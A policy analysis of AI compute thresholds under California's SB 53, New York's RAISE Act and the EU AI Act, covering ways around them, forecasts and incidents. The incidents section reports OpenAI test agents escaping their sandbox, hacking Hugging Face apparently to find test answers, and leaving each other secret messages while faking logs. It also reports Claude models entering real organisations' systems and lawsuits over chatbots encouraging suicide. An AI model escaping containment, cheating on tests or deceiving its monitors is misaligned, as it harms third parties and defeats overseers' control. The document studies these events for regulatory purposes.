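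Fine-tuning mainly improves narrow skills. Pistillo and Villalobos show three families of models, one of them specialised in mathematics, whose test scores rose after fine-tuning with less than 10 per cent of the original compute. General ability improved much less, by about 2 per cent when fine-tuning used 14.4 per cent of the original compute. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP could be fine-tuned that much and reach a total of about 9.2 × 10^25, still below the American threshold. The gain in a narrow skill may be enough for someone who wants a model for only one task.

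Reinforcement learning can make a much larger difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the thresholds, but a developer can use more of its compute for that stage and less for initial training. Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more work into post-training a smaller model (listed in *AI software progress*).

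A developer can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it, which Pistillo and Villalobos call model expansion. They estimate that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. With a 76 per cent saving, a model that would otherwise take 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train would take 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold.

For inference compute, which none of the thresholds count, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that compares it with training compute. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

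effective orders of magnitude = those of training + 0.7 × those of extra inference

Take a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that does 10,000 times the usual computation on each question:

24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8

This is equivalent to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP of training, which Ord rounds to 10^27. To match a model at the American threshold of 10^26, it would need about 700 times the usual computation, or 2.9 extra orders of magnitude. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one using this much computation would cost about $7, which is too much for a free chatbot but very little for a task worth thousands of dollars.

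Pistillo and Villalobos give similar figures. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute for inference usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and programming, the reduction can reach a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute.

Extra inference helps most when a model can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming, or when the work has many steps. Ord also points out that many methods reach a plateau, after which more computation doesn't help. Developers were raising these plateaus quickly when he wrote, and OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. The user pays for the extra computation every time, so extra inference is more useful to a well-funded group than to one person with a laptop.

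### What small models can do on ordinary hardware

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six tests. The best model scored 52 per cent, and the size of model needed for an average score of 35 per cent had fallen about tenfold in a year. Training compute did not necessarily fall as much, because a smaller model may be trained on more tokens. If a developer trains a model a tenth of the size on three times as many tokens, compute falls only by a factor of 3.3.

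Puri then took past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, and divided each into its text, images and audio. Using measurements of how much computing small models needed to produce this material, Puri ran repeated simulations with varied assumptions, such as message length. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware.

The result covers only the computing power these campaigns need, not whether they would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, but other experiments make it plausible that they are. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people recognised computer-generated speech only about 60 per cent of the time.

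Puri also measured ordinary workloads, such as transcribing calls and predicting protein structures, and each needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit on computing power strict enough to prevent the campaigns would therefore also stop much legitimate business and research.

Most of these harms are outside the aim of the frontier laws, but cyberattacks are closer to it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The developer has not published its training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.7, released ten months earlier, took 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. An attack on one browser is far from a catastrophe, but developers test frontier models for the skill it requires.

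### Whether dangers appear first in the largest models

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept that small models catch up. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 article, argues that the thresholds exist to find dangers that no model poses yet. The models trained with the most compute had consistently been the most capable, so a new ability, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, would probably appear in one of them first. Compute would serve as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler also propose, and the threshold could be raised if tests of the largest models found nothing dangerous. Testing every new model instead would be very expensive for start-ups, and most of the models tested could not be dangerous.

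The measured lags partly support this argument. Closed models were ahead in every comparison above, so testing the best ones would have given some warning of what open models could do later. Companies also have stronger internal models, and the warning could come earlier if they test these and share the results before release.

But the warning period is only four to seven months, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's concern that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. In that time, a software company can fix flaws that a frontier model has found, and many of its customers can install the fixes, but governments usually need longer. The United States took about a year to restrict Nvidia's A800 chip, and that did not require a new law. Test results from frontier models are therefore useful mainly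 to people who already have a plan.

McCandlish's statement is a more serious problem for the argument because it suggests that some models can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-5 is an earlier example. It used about an eighth of the compute of Grok 4, released a month before, but scored higher, and it was also below the American threshold. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* had suggested placing a threshold between the compute of GPT-4 and that expected for GPT-5. A threshold of 10^26, chosen because GPT-5 was expected to exceed it, would have missed GPT-5.

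A lower threshold would answer much of this objection. GPT-5's estimated compute is more than six times the EU threshold, and the EU's top tier probably covers many of the Claude models that fall outside the state laws. If Anthropic's strongest models did exceed 10^26, as Nesov guesses, the models that state law covers would still be the first to show many new dangers, so the argument for testing frontier models first would also hold.

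## Incidents involving models outside the rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. Some accounts attribute this to the law's compute threshold, others to its definition of a reportable incident, and others to the models still being under test. A lower threshold would help only if the first explanation is right.

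### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally prevent hacking switched off, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The California Assembly's background paper for a legislative hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions in about four days. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly available, and OpenAI described another as more capable and not yet released.

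SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and a developer has to report only these.

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Access to, theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or injury | No: no known injuries, and the agents attacked another company's servers |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | No: nobody has reported damage on that scale |
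| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | No: OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The break-in was the type of event the law is about. The law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. However, the break-in did not cause enough harm to meet that definition.

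The fourth kind of incident requires no injury or damage, but the text on AGORA limits it to behavior "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this exception to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running. But "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If they did so to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, the exception arguably does not apply. The state would then have to judge whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

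California officials concluded that the event was not reportable. At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that it "did not meet the threshold". The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the agents' secret messages later that month, so Snow may not have known about them. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither statement explains why the event did not count as the fourth kind of incident. The Assembly's background paper omits that kind, listing only death, injury and billion-dollar damage.

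Snow was talking about the threshold for reporting an incident, but the word "threshold" may have encouraged the idea that compute was the reason. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so outsiders cannot rule out that one or both were below 10^26 FLOP. If they were, SB 53 would not have required a report even if the agents had killed someone. But if both were above it, the first three kinds of incident would still not have applied. Compute may therefore have been an additional reason, but the outcome can be explained without it.

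Testing did not exempt the models from the law either. The reporting duty applies to a developer's frontier models whether or not it has released them, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. Large developers must also explain in their safety frameworks how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The testing exception applies only to the fourth kind of incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has nevertheless asked the state to extend the law explicitly to models in training or evaluation. The change would remove doubt about whether the law covers a model that is still in training and has not yet passed 10^26 operations.

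The state's later proposals fit this reading. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September Governor Newsom asked for ways to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. Its recommendations include wider incident reporting and, separately, baseline standards for all AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Wider reporting would deal with an event like the Hugging Face break-in. The baseline standards concern which developers the rules cover, and there is no sign that the state thought limits on that coverage had kept the break-in outside the rules.

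### How the definition became narrow

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required more reports. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the July 2025 draft covered theft of or tampering with model weights that could lead to safety risks, but a September amendment limited this to cases of death or injury. The legislature thus moved from requiring reports on signs of danger to requiring them only for harm that has already happened. The change would not have affected the Hugging Face case, since the agents are not known to have taken OpenAI's weights.

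New York's original RAISE Act, by contrast, would have required developers to report events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. That wording would probably have covered the break-in if the models met the act's compute and cost conditions. New York dropped the wording when it adopted California's definitions.

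Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the event too. Wiener has an interest in this argument, but the text of the bill supports it. SB 1047 had the same 10^26 threshold and a minimum training cost of $100 million, but it also counted a model's autonomous behaviour as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

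California could still act under other laws. The attorney general opened an investigation and in the autumn subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its models' security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices and that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). No court has yet ruled on these claims. Punishing a company for a public incident does not replace requiring companies to report incidents that are not yet public.

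After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test logs and found three similar incidents, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, said at the August hearing that someone had connected the test environments to the internet by mistake and that the models believed they were still in an exercise (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents, or others at Meta and OpenAI. Compute could be a second reason the law did not cover Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but he did not name them, so the models in these three incidents could be on either side of it.

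### Attacks with cheap open-weight models

The models in these test incidents came from the largest developers, but criminals often use cheaper ones. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

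Cheap open models are probably outside the American top tiers, and many are outside the EU's too. Some also have weaker safeguards than the models in those tiers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the resold access may have been to covered models, and we don't know how many attacks came from each source, so we can't attribute the whole rise to uncovered models.

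The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of known ones, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. If so, testing more models for new abilities would have done little to stop them. The victims mainly needed better defences, just as most victims of WannaCry had needed to install an available patch.

Stopping nearly all attacks is less reassuring when attacks become much cheaper, because attackers can make more attempts. Suppose an organisation's defences stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent. With 100 attempts a year, it can expect one successful attack every ten years, but with 10,000 it can expect ten every year. In practice, attempts are not independent, because the same defence will usually stop every copy of the same attack, but a persistent attacker can keep trying different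 ones.

Installing updates in time is also getting harder. Guru cited figures from the security company Mandiant showing that the average time attackers took to start exploiting a newly discovered flaw fell from about two months in 2018 to about five days in 2023. A hospital that installs updates once a month would have been reasonably safe at the 2018 average but not at the 2023 one.

A lower threshold would place duties on some developers of cheap models, who might then test their safeguards before release. They still could not withdraw downloaded copies or see how people use them. In 2025, Anthropic could see that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, so it shut down the group's access and warned the victims. According to Guru, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, using ordinary, publicly available hacking tools. If the group had run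 a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer would not have seen how it was being used.

Security duties on likely targets apply whichever model an attacker uses. The EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations to manage their security risks and report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Such a rule addresses the problem the NCSC identified better than a compute threshold does.

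### Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users

The most serious allegations about a widely used older model concern GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default until August 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that month, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian allege that the model encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family before he died in April 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

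Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions and mental breakdowns. They also name GPT-4o and allege that OpenAI released it too soon, despite internal warnings. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

State governments have since brought broader cases. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with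 the states on rules for the whole industry. The suits concern ChatGPT as a product, and its default model has changed several times, so they cannot all be linked to one model.

No frontier law applied to GPT-4o when the deaths occurred in 2025. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the model was probably below its threshold. A threshold of 10^25 would have included the model, but the law probably still would not have covered the harm. SB 53 does count a single death if it results from "loss of control", a term it does not define. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot that encourages suicide is out of its developer's control, but the phrase more naturally describes a model that escapes or resists oversight.

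European law comes closer to covering these incidents. GPT-4o is probably above the EU threshold, and the AI Act counts even a single death as a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. The obstacle is the grace period for older models, which outlasted GPT-4o's time in ChatGPT.

Character.AI, a smaller company that offers conversations with fictional characters, faced similar allegations earlier. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. Character.AI had trained its own models but did not publish how much compute it used, and its revenue was far below the threshold for the heavier state duties. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, now requires companies of any size to have a protocol on suicide.

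### What the public record leaves out

Companies decide which of these incidents to disclose. When KQED reported on the break-in in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped a test environment, and no law required other companies to do so. Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. By November the governor's office was referring to dozens of recent incidents.

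Even the Hugging Face case is only partly documented. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood Research investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. SB 53 will not fill many of these gaps, because companies' reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state is due to publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

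Lawsuits give another partial record. A family can sue over ChatGPT because they can often recover the conversations and identify a company able to pay damages. If someone came to similar harm while using an anonymous open-weight model on a laptop, there might be no company to sue. The number of suits is also a poor measure of the rate of harm, because ChatGPT has far more users than most chatbots and nobody has published comparable counts of use and harm for other models. A dozen suits against OpenAI therefore cannot show that GPT-4o was more dangerous per conversation than a small model that has drawn no suits.

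### Which change would have covered each incident

A rule applies to an incident only if it covers both the model and the type of event. The table separates changes to the compute threshold, changes to the trigger (such as using the number of users instead of compute) and changes to the duty.

| Incident | Lower compute threshold | Different trigger | Different duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Not enough | Not enough | Yes, if developers must report loss of control without injury |
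| Anthropic's three test incidents | Possibly necessary, but not enough | A capability test could cover the models, but not the events | Yes, if the rule also covers the models |
| Attacks with cheap open-weight models | Covers more developers, but stops few attacks | Same | Security duties for likely targets |
| Alleged harm from GPT-4o | Covers the model, but probably not the harm | A user threshold covers the model, but not the harm | Yes, duties for chatbots |
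| Alleged harm from Character.AI | Unclear, because its compute is unknown | Depends on the number of users | Yes, duties for chatbots |

The duty matters most in all five rows, but the choice of cases favours that result. The break-in became famous because a leading company's models carried it out, and the lawsuits concern a kind of harm that frontier laws were not written to prevent. Only the compute threshold would matter in an incident like the earlier hypothetical attack, in which someone uses a cheap model to kill more than 50 people, and none of the five incidents comes close to that.

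The threshold could matter more if California changes only the definition of an incident. If the state made every serious loss of control reportable but kept the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the developer of a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP would still not have to report that the model had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems.

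## Forecasts behind the thresholds

A fixed compute threshold stays useful only if its drafters correctly judge how much compute future models will need and which models people will use. Official documents from 2023 discuss future compute needs briefly and future use hardly at all. Researchers have since forecast how many models will pass each threshold, but not how many people will use the models below it.

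### What drafters expected in 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order did not explain the figure, which applied only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The department then had to update those conditions regularly. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among those who recommended 10^26.

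No known model had reached that level. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the compute used for notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At 4.5-fold growth, the time from GPT-4 to a model at 10^26 would be:

ln(10^26 ÷ (2.1 × 10^25)) ÷ ln(4.5) ≈ 1.0 year

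GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a drafter who extended this trend would have expected the first covered model in spring 2024. That timing fits an order meant to cover only the next generation of models. The first covered model, Grok 3, actually came out in February 2025.

The EU set its threshold to cover models that already existed. In a December 2023 Q&A, the Commission explained that 10^25 FLOPs covered the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose abilities nobody yet understood well enough. It called compute a first proxy for capability and expected to raise or lower the threshold as tests and training methods improved.

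The Center for Data Innovation complains that neither threshold has a strong technical basis. The criticism is fair, since neither document based its figure on a measured danger. But the drafters did not expect the figures to last. According to IT之家, Anthropic took a similar view of SB 53. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the bill, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

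### Epoch AI's forecast

The most detailed public forecast is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from May of that year. The researchers first projected the largest training run in each future year from three inputs: the cost of the hardware, the computing speed that a dollar buys and the length of the run. At the start of 2025 the largest cluster cost about $3 billion. If each chip cost $36,000 with its share of servers and networking, the middle of the researchers' range, that would buy about 83,000 chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed for 100 days, they could perform:

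83,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, which came out that February, is 4.6 × 10^26, so these inputs give roughly the right answer.

The researchers then estimated how much less compute other models would use than the largest. They based this on the pattern from 2010 to 2024, in which a few models came close to the largest training run and many used far less. For each of three scenarios, they projected the number of new models each year, drew that many from the pattern and counted those above each threshold.

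| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

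In the median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and more than 100 models exceed 10^27 by 2030. Epoch AI gives each scenario an 80 per cent confidence interval. The intervals account for uncertainty about hardware, the length of runs and the spread of compute among models, but not about spending or the number of models, which differ between scenarios. Epoch AI does not say how likely each scenario is, so any count from 10 to 80 at the start of 2027 would be consistent with the forecast.

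The aggressive scenario is implausible by 2030 because training would require about 700 gigawatts of electricity, while the researchers expected all AI data centres together to use about 100. They had already cut the scenario's spending on the largest cluster from $2 trillion to $1 trillion because the first version needed even more power.

To test the method, the researchers used only data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024 above each of four high thresholds. The predictions were off by an average of five models. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. But the test extrapolated past growth in compute instead of calculating future growth from spending on hardware, so it tested only part of the method. An error of five also matters much more when the forecast is 10 models than when it is 80.

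The forecast leaves out many smaller models. It counts only "notable" ones, such as those that set records, cost a lot to train or have many users. It also counts each new training run once, however many versions the developer makes from it. In 2025 at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. Leaving out the other models has little effect on the count at 10^26 FLOP now, but the effect will grow as the largest training runs move beyond that level.

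The Center for Data Innovation cites the forecast as evidence that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover hundreds. Covering that many would be a serious problem if regulators had to examine each model. If the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations can help someone build a weapon, the two-hundredth probably can too, so its developer should still test it. The burden also depends on the number of developers, which Epoch AI did not forecast. Under the state laws, ten large companies with 20 models each would need ten safety frameworks, one each, plus a separate report for every new model.

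### Counting models in 2026

Epoch AI's median forecast was 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 a year later. No reliable count exists to compare with this forecast. In 2025 Epoch AI identified 33 models with at least 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. It estimated that only two of the 33, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26 FLOP. It was unsure about Opus 4, which it thought had probably taken between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

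Epoch AI later also put Grok 4 above 10^26. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra. That makes four named models, far fewer than 30, but half the models in Epoch AI's data have no estimate, including almost all the leading models of the past year (Ritchie, 2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*).

Secrecy can also make a count too high. When a developer published no training details, Epoch AI often inferred a model's compute from its test scores, using models with known compute as a guide. For models whose compute Epoch AI could check, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method overestimates compute for unusually efficient developers, who get better scores from the same amount. Epoch AI gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because training had become more efficient since the models used as a guide were released.

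Bachler (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that outside estimates of training compute can be off by a factor of 30 or more. A model estimated at 10^26 FLOP might have used only 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold.

Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had advanced the frontier with Claude using less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI assumed that the largest runs would keep growing and did not model the effect of better algorithms. A leading developer that can advance the frontier with less compute has less need to pass the 10^26 threshold, which gives some reason to expect fewer than 30 models above it. But the total also depends on OpenAI, Google, xAI and others, which may have used much more compute for each model.

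A regulator could not work out how much use a tier covers from even a perfect count of the models in it. Epoch AI's list has one entry for Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, and one for GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default for more than a year. It leaves out OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which were probably too small. Suppose exactly 30 models exceed 10^26 in January 2027. The tier would cover most chatbot use if those models run the main chatbots, but very little if developers mainly use them to train smaller models for the public.

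### Early predictions about cheap and open models

Several people predicted in 2023 and 2024 that cheap or open models would spread. Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, argued in a memo leaked in May 2023 that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. By 2025 closed models still had about 95 per cent of revenue, according to research cited by Longpre and colleagues. Sernau could reply that open models were still months behind, and so not as good. He was right that people would run capable small models on their own computers.

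When Meta released its 405-billion-parameter Llama model in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg predicted that most developers would begin to use mainly open models, and that Llama would become the industry's most advanced model family from 2025. He was wrong about Llama, which had no model among OpenRouter's ten leading open-weight models by August 2025. The evidence for the other prediction is mixed. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, handled more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter in one week of November 2026, but Menlo Ventures estimated that American companies still used mainly closed models in late 2025.

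*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a yearly set of predictions that the report later grades. One prediction, from October 2024, was that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 did so in January 2025.

The best of these predictions was about capability, which can be tested quickly. The predictions about use were vaguer and less accurate. Three forecasters chosen with hindsight are too few to measure anyone's skill, and none gave probabilities.

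### Research on forecasting adoption

Studies of older technologies also suggest that experts are better at predicting what will exist than how many people will use it. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely. Richard Albright found that by 2000 about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had arrived roughly as predicted, compared with fewer than half in other fields.

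To forecast the number of users, researchers often use a formula that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969:

new users in a year = (*p* + *q* × *N* ÷ *m*) × (*m* − *N*)

Here *N* is the number of people who already use the product and *m* is the number who eventually will. The rate at which people adopt it independently is *p*, and *q* measures the influence of existing users. Typical values are 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 for *q*. If a product will eventually have 100 million users, it gains 3 million in its first year. Once it has 30 million, it gains about 10 million a year:

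(0.03 + 0.38 × 0.3) × 70 million ≈ 10 million

Nobody knows *m* in the early years, when a regulator most needs the forecast. In 1997 Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed that estimates of *m* from early data tend to be too low, and are often close to the number of people who have already adopted the product. A regulator who fitted the formula to a cheap model's first months would probably conclude that its growth was nearly over. IDC's forecast for low-cost laptops was also too low.

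The formula also assumes that people adopt a product once and keep it. That assumption fits televisions, and perhaps chatbots as a whole, but not a particular AI model, because a company can move hundreds of millions of people to a new default overnight.

### Early signs, scenarios and dated forecasts

Regulators can rely less on long-range forecasts if they watch for signs that an uncovered model is about to spread. One sign is a low price, particularly for matching what last year's covered models could do. Another is a high download count, if the count includes only recent models and leaves out automated tests. The third is modest hardware requirements, because a model that runs on an ordinary laptop can reach people who would never rent a server. Each sign can mislead on its own, since a company may sell access below cost and a model that runs on a laptop may still have few users. A model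 that shows all three deserves a closer look.

In a scenario exercise, participants take each condition in a legal definition and look for a realistic, dangerous system that would fall outside the definition by failing that condition. An exercise during the drafting of the 2023 executive order could have revealed two of today's main gaps. That March, Stanford researchers had used an OpenAI model's answers to train a small model called Alpaca for less than $600. In July, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI had described how developers could use more inference compute in place of some training compute.

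The same exercise can test proposals for international agreements. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, which would allow developers to publish better algorithms because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. That reasoning fails if smaller, unmonitored clusters can exploit them too.

Such exercises produce possibilities without saying how likely they are, so regulators also need forecasts with dates and probabilities. One might be: "There is a 70 per cent chance that models below 10^26 FLOP will handle most of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2027." A common way to grade it is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

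If it happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

If it does not: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. After a few dozen forecasts, a regulator would know whether its staff had beaten that score. A forecast that depends on the training compute of OpenRouter's most used models would be impossible to grade today, because the developers of several of those models have not disclosed it.

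### A backtest of the 2023 thresholds

The table backtests the two thresholds from late 2023 by applying them to four of the most popular AI products two years later. The user numbers are the companies' own, from May to October 2025. Llama 4's compute is calculated with the usual formula from 17 billion active parameters and 22 or 40 trillion tokens, depending on the version. The figure for GPT-5 is Epoch AI's speculative estimate.

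| Product | Users | Main model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI search summaries | 2 billion a month | A version of Gemini | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month | Llama 4 | 2–4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| ChatGPT | 800 million a week | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Gemini app | 650 million a month | Gemini 2.5 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |

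The four products had 4.45 billion users in total, counting a person once for each product. For the European threshold, the lowest possible share includes only ChatGPT, and the highest also includes both Google products:

Lowest: 0.8 ÷ 4.45 ≈ 18%

Highest: (0.8 + 2 + 0.65) ÷ 4.45 ≈ 78%

For the American threshold, the share is between zero and 60 per cent. Both ranges exist only because Google has not disclosed two figures. If GPT-5's true compute was above 10^26, the American share would also be 18 to 78 per cent.

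The calculation is rough because ChatGPT's weekly figure understates its users compared with the monthly figures, and because ChatGPT moved free users to a smaller model once they reached a limit. Llama 4, the model behind Meta AI, had a billion users and was below the European threshold. Meta trained it with help from a much larger model, Behemoth, which was above the threshold at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

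Downloads give a much lower share for the European threshold, only 1 to 1.5 per cent in Lambert and Brand's lists from May 2026.

A regulator could repeat this test every year with three kinds of data: each model's training compute, the share of each product's requests that each model answers, and the number of requests from the regulator's territory. Bachler and Ritchie argue that companies already track their compute and could publish it immediately. A company could limit the competitive harm by stating only whether a model's training compute is below 10^25, between 10^25 and 10^26, or above 10^26. In the backtest, two such answers from Google would have replaced each range with a single figure.

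Companies would also have to count in the same way. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that most estimates include only the final pre-training run, which is less than the EU counts. Open-weight models would remain the hardest to include, but cloud companies could report how many tokens they process with each one.

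## Ways to revise or replace a threshold

Revision lag is the time between a change in the technology or market and the date on which a revised rule takes effect. It has three parts:

revision lag = time to notice + time to decide + time to bring the new rule into force

California's response to the Hugging Face break-in will probably take about a year and a half. The state learned of the event quickly because OpenAI disclosed it in July 2026, but deciding how to respond takes longer. Governor Newsom ordered new recommendations on 18 September and released them on 18 November. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027 (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*,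 2026), so a law passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, about 17 months after the break-in.

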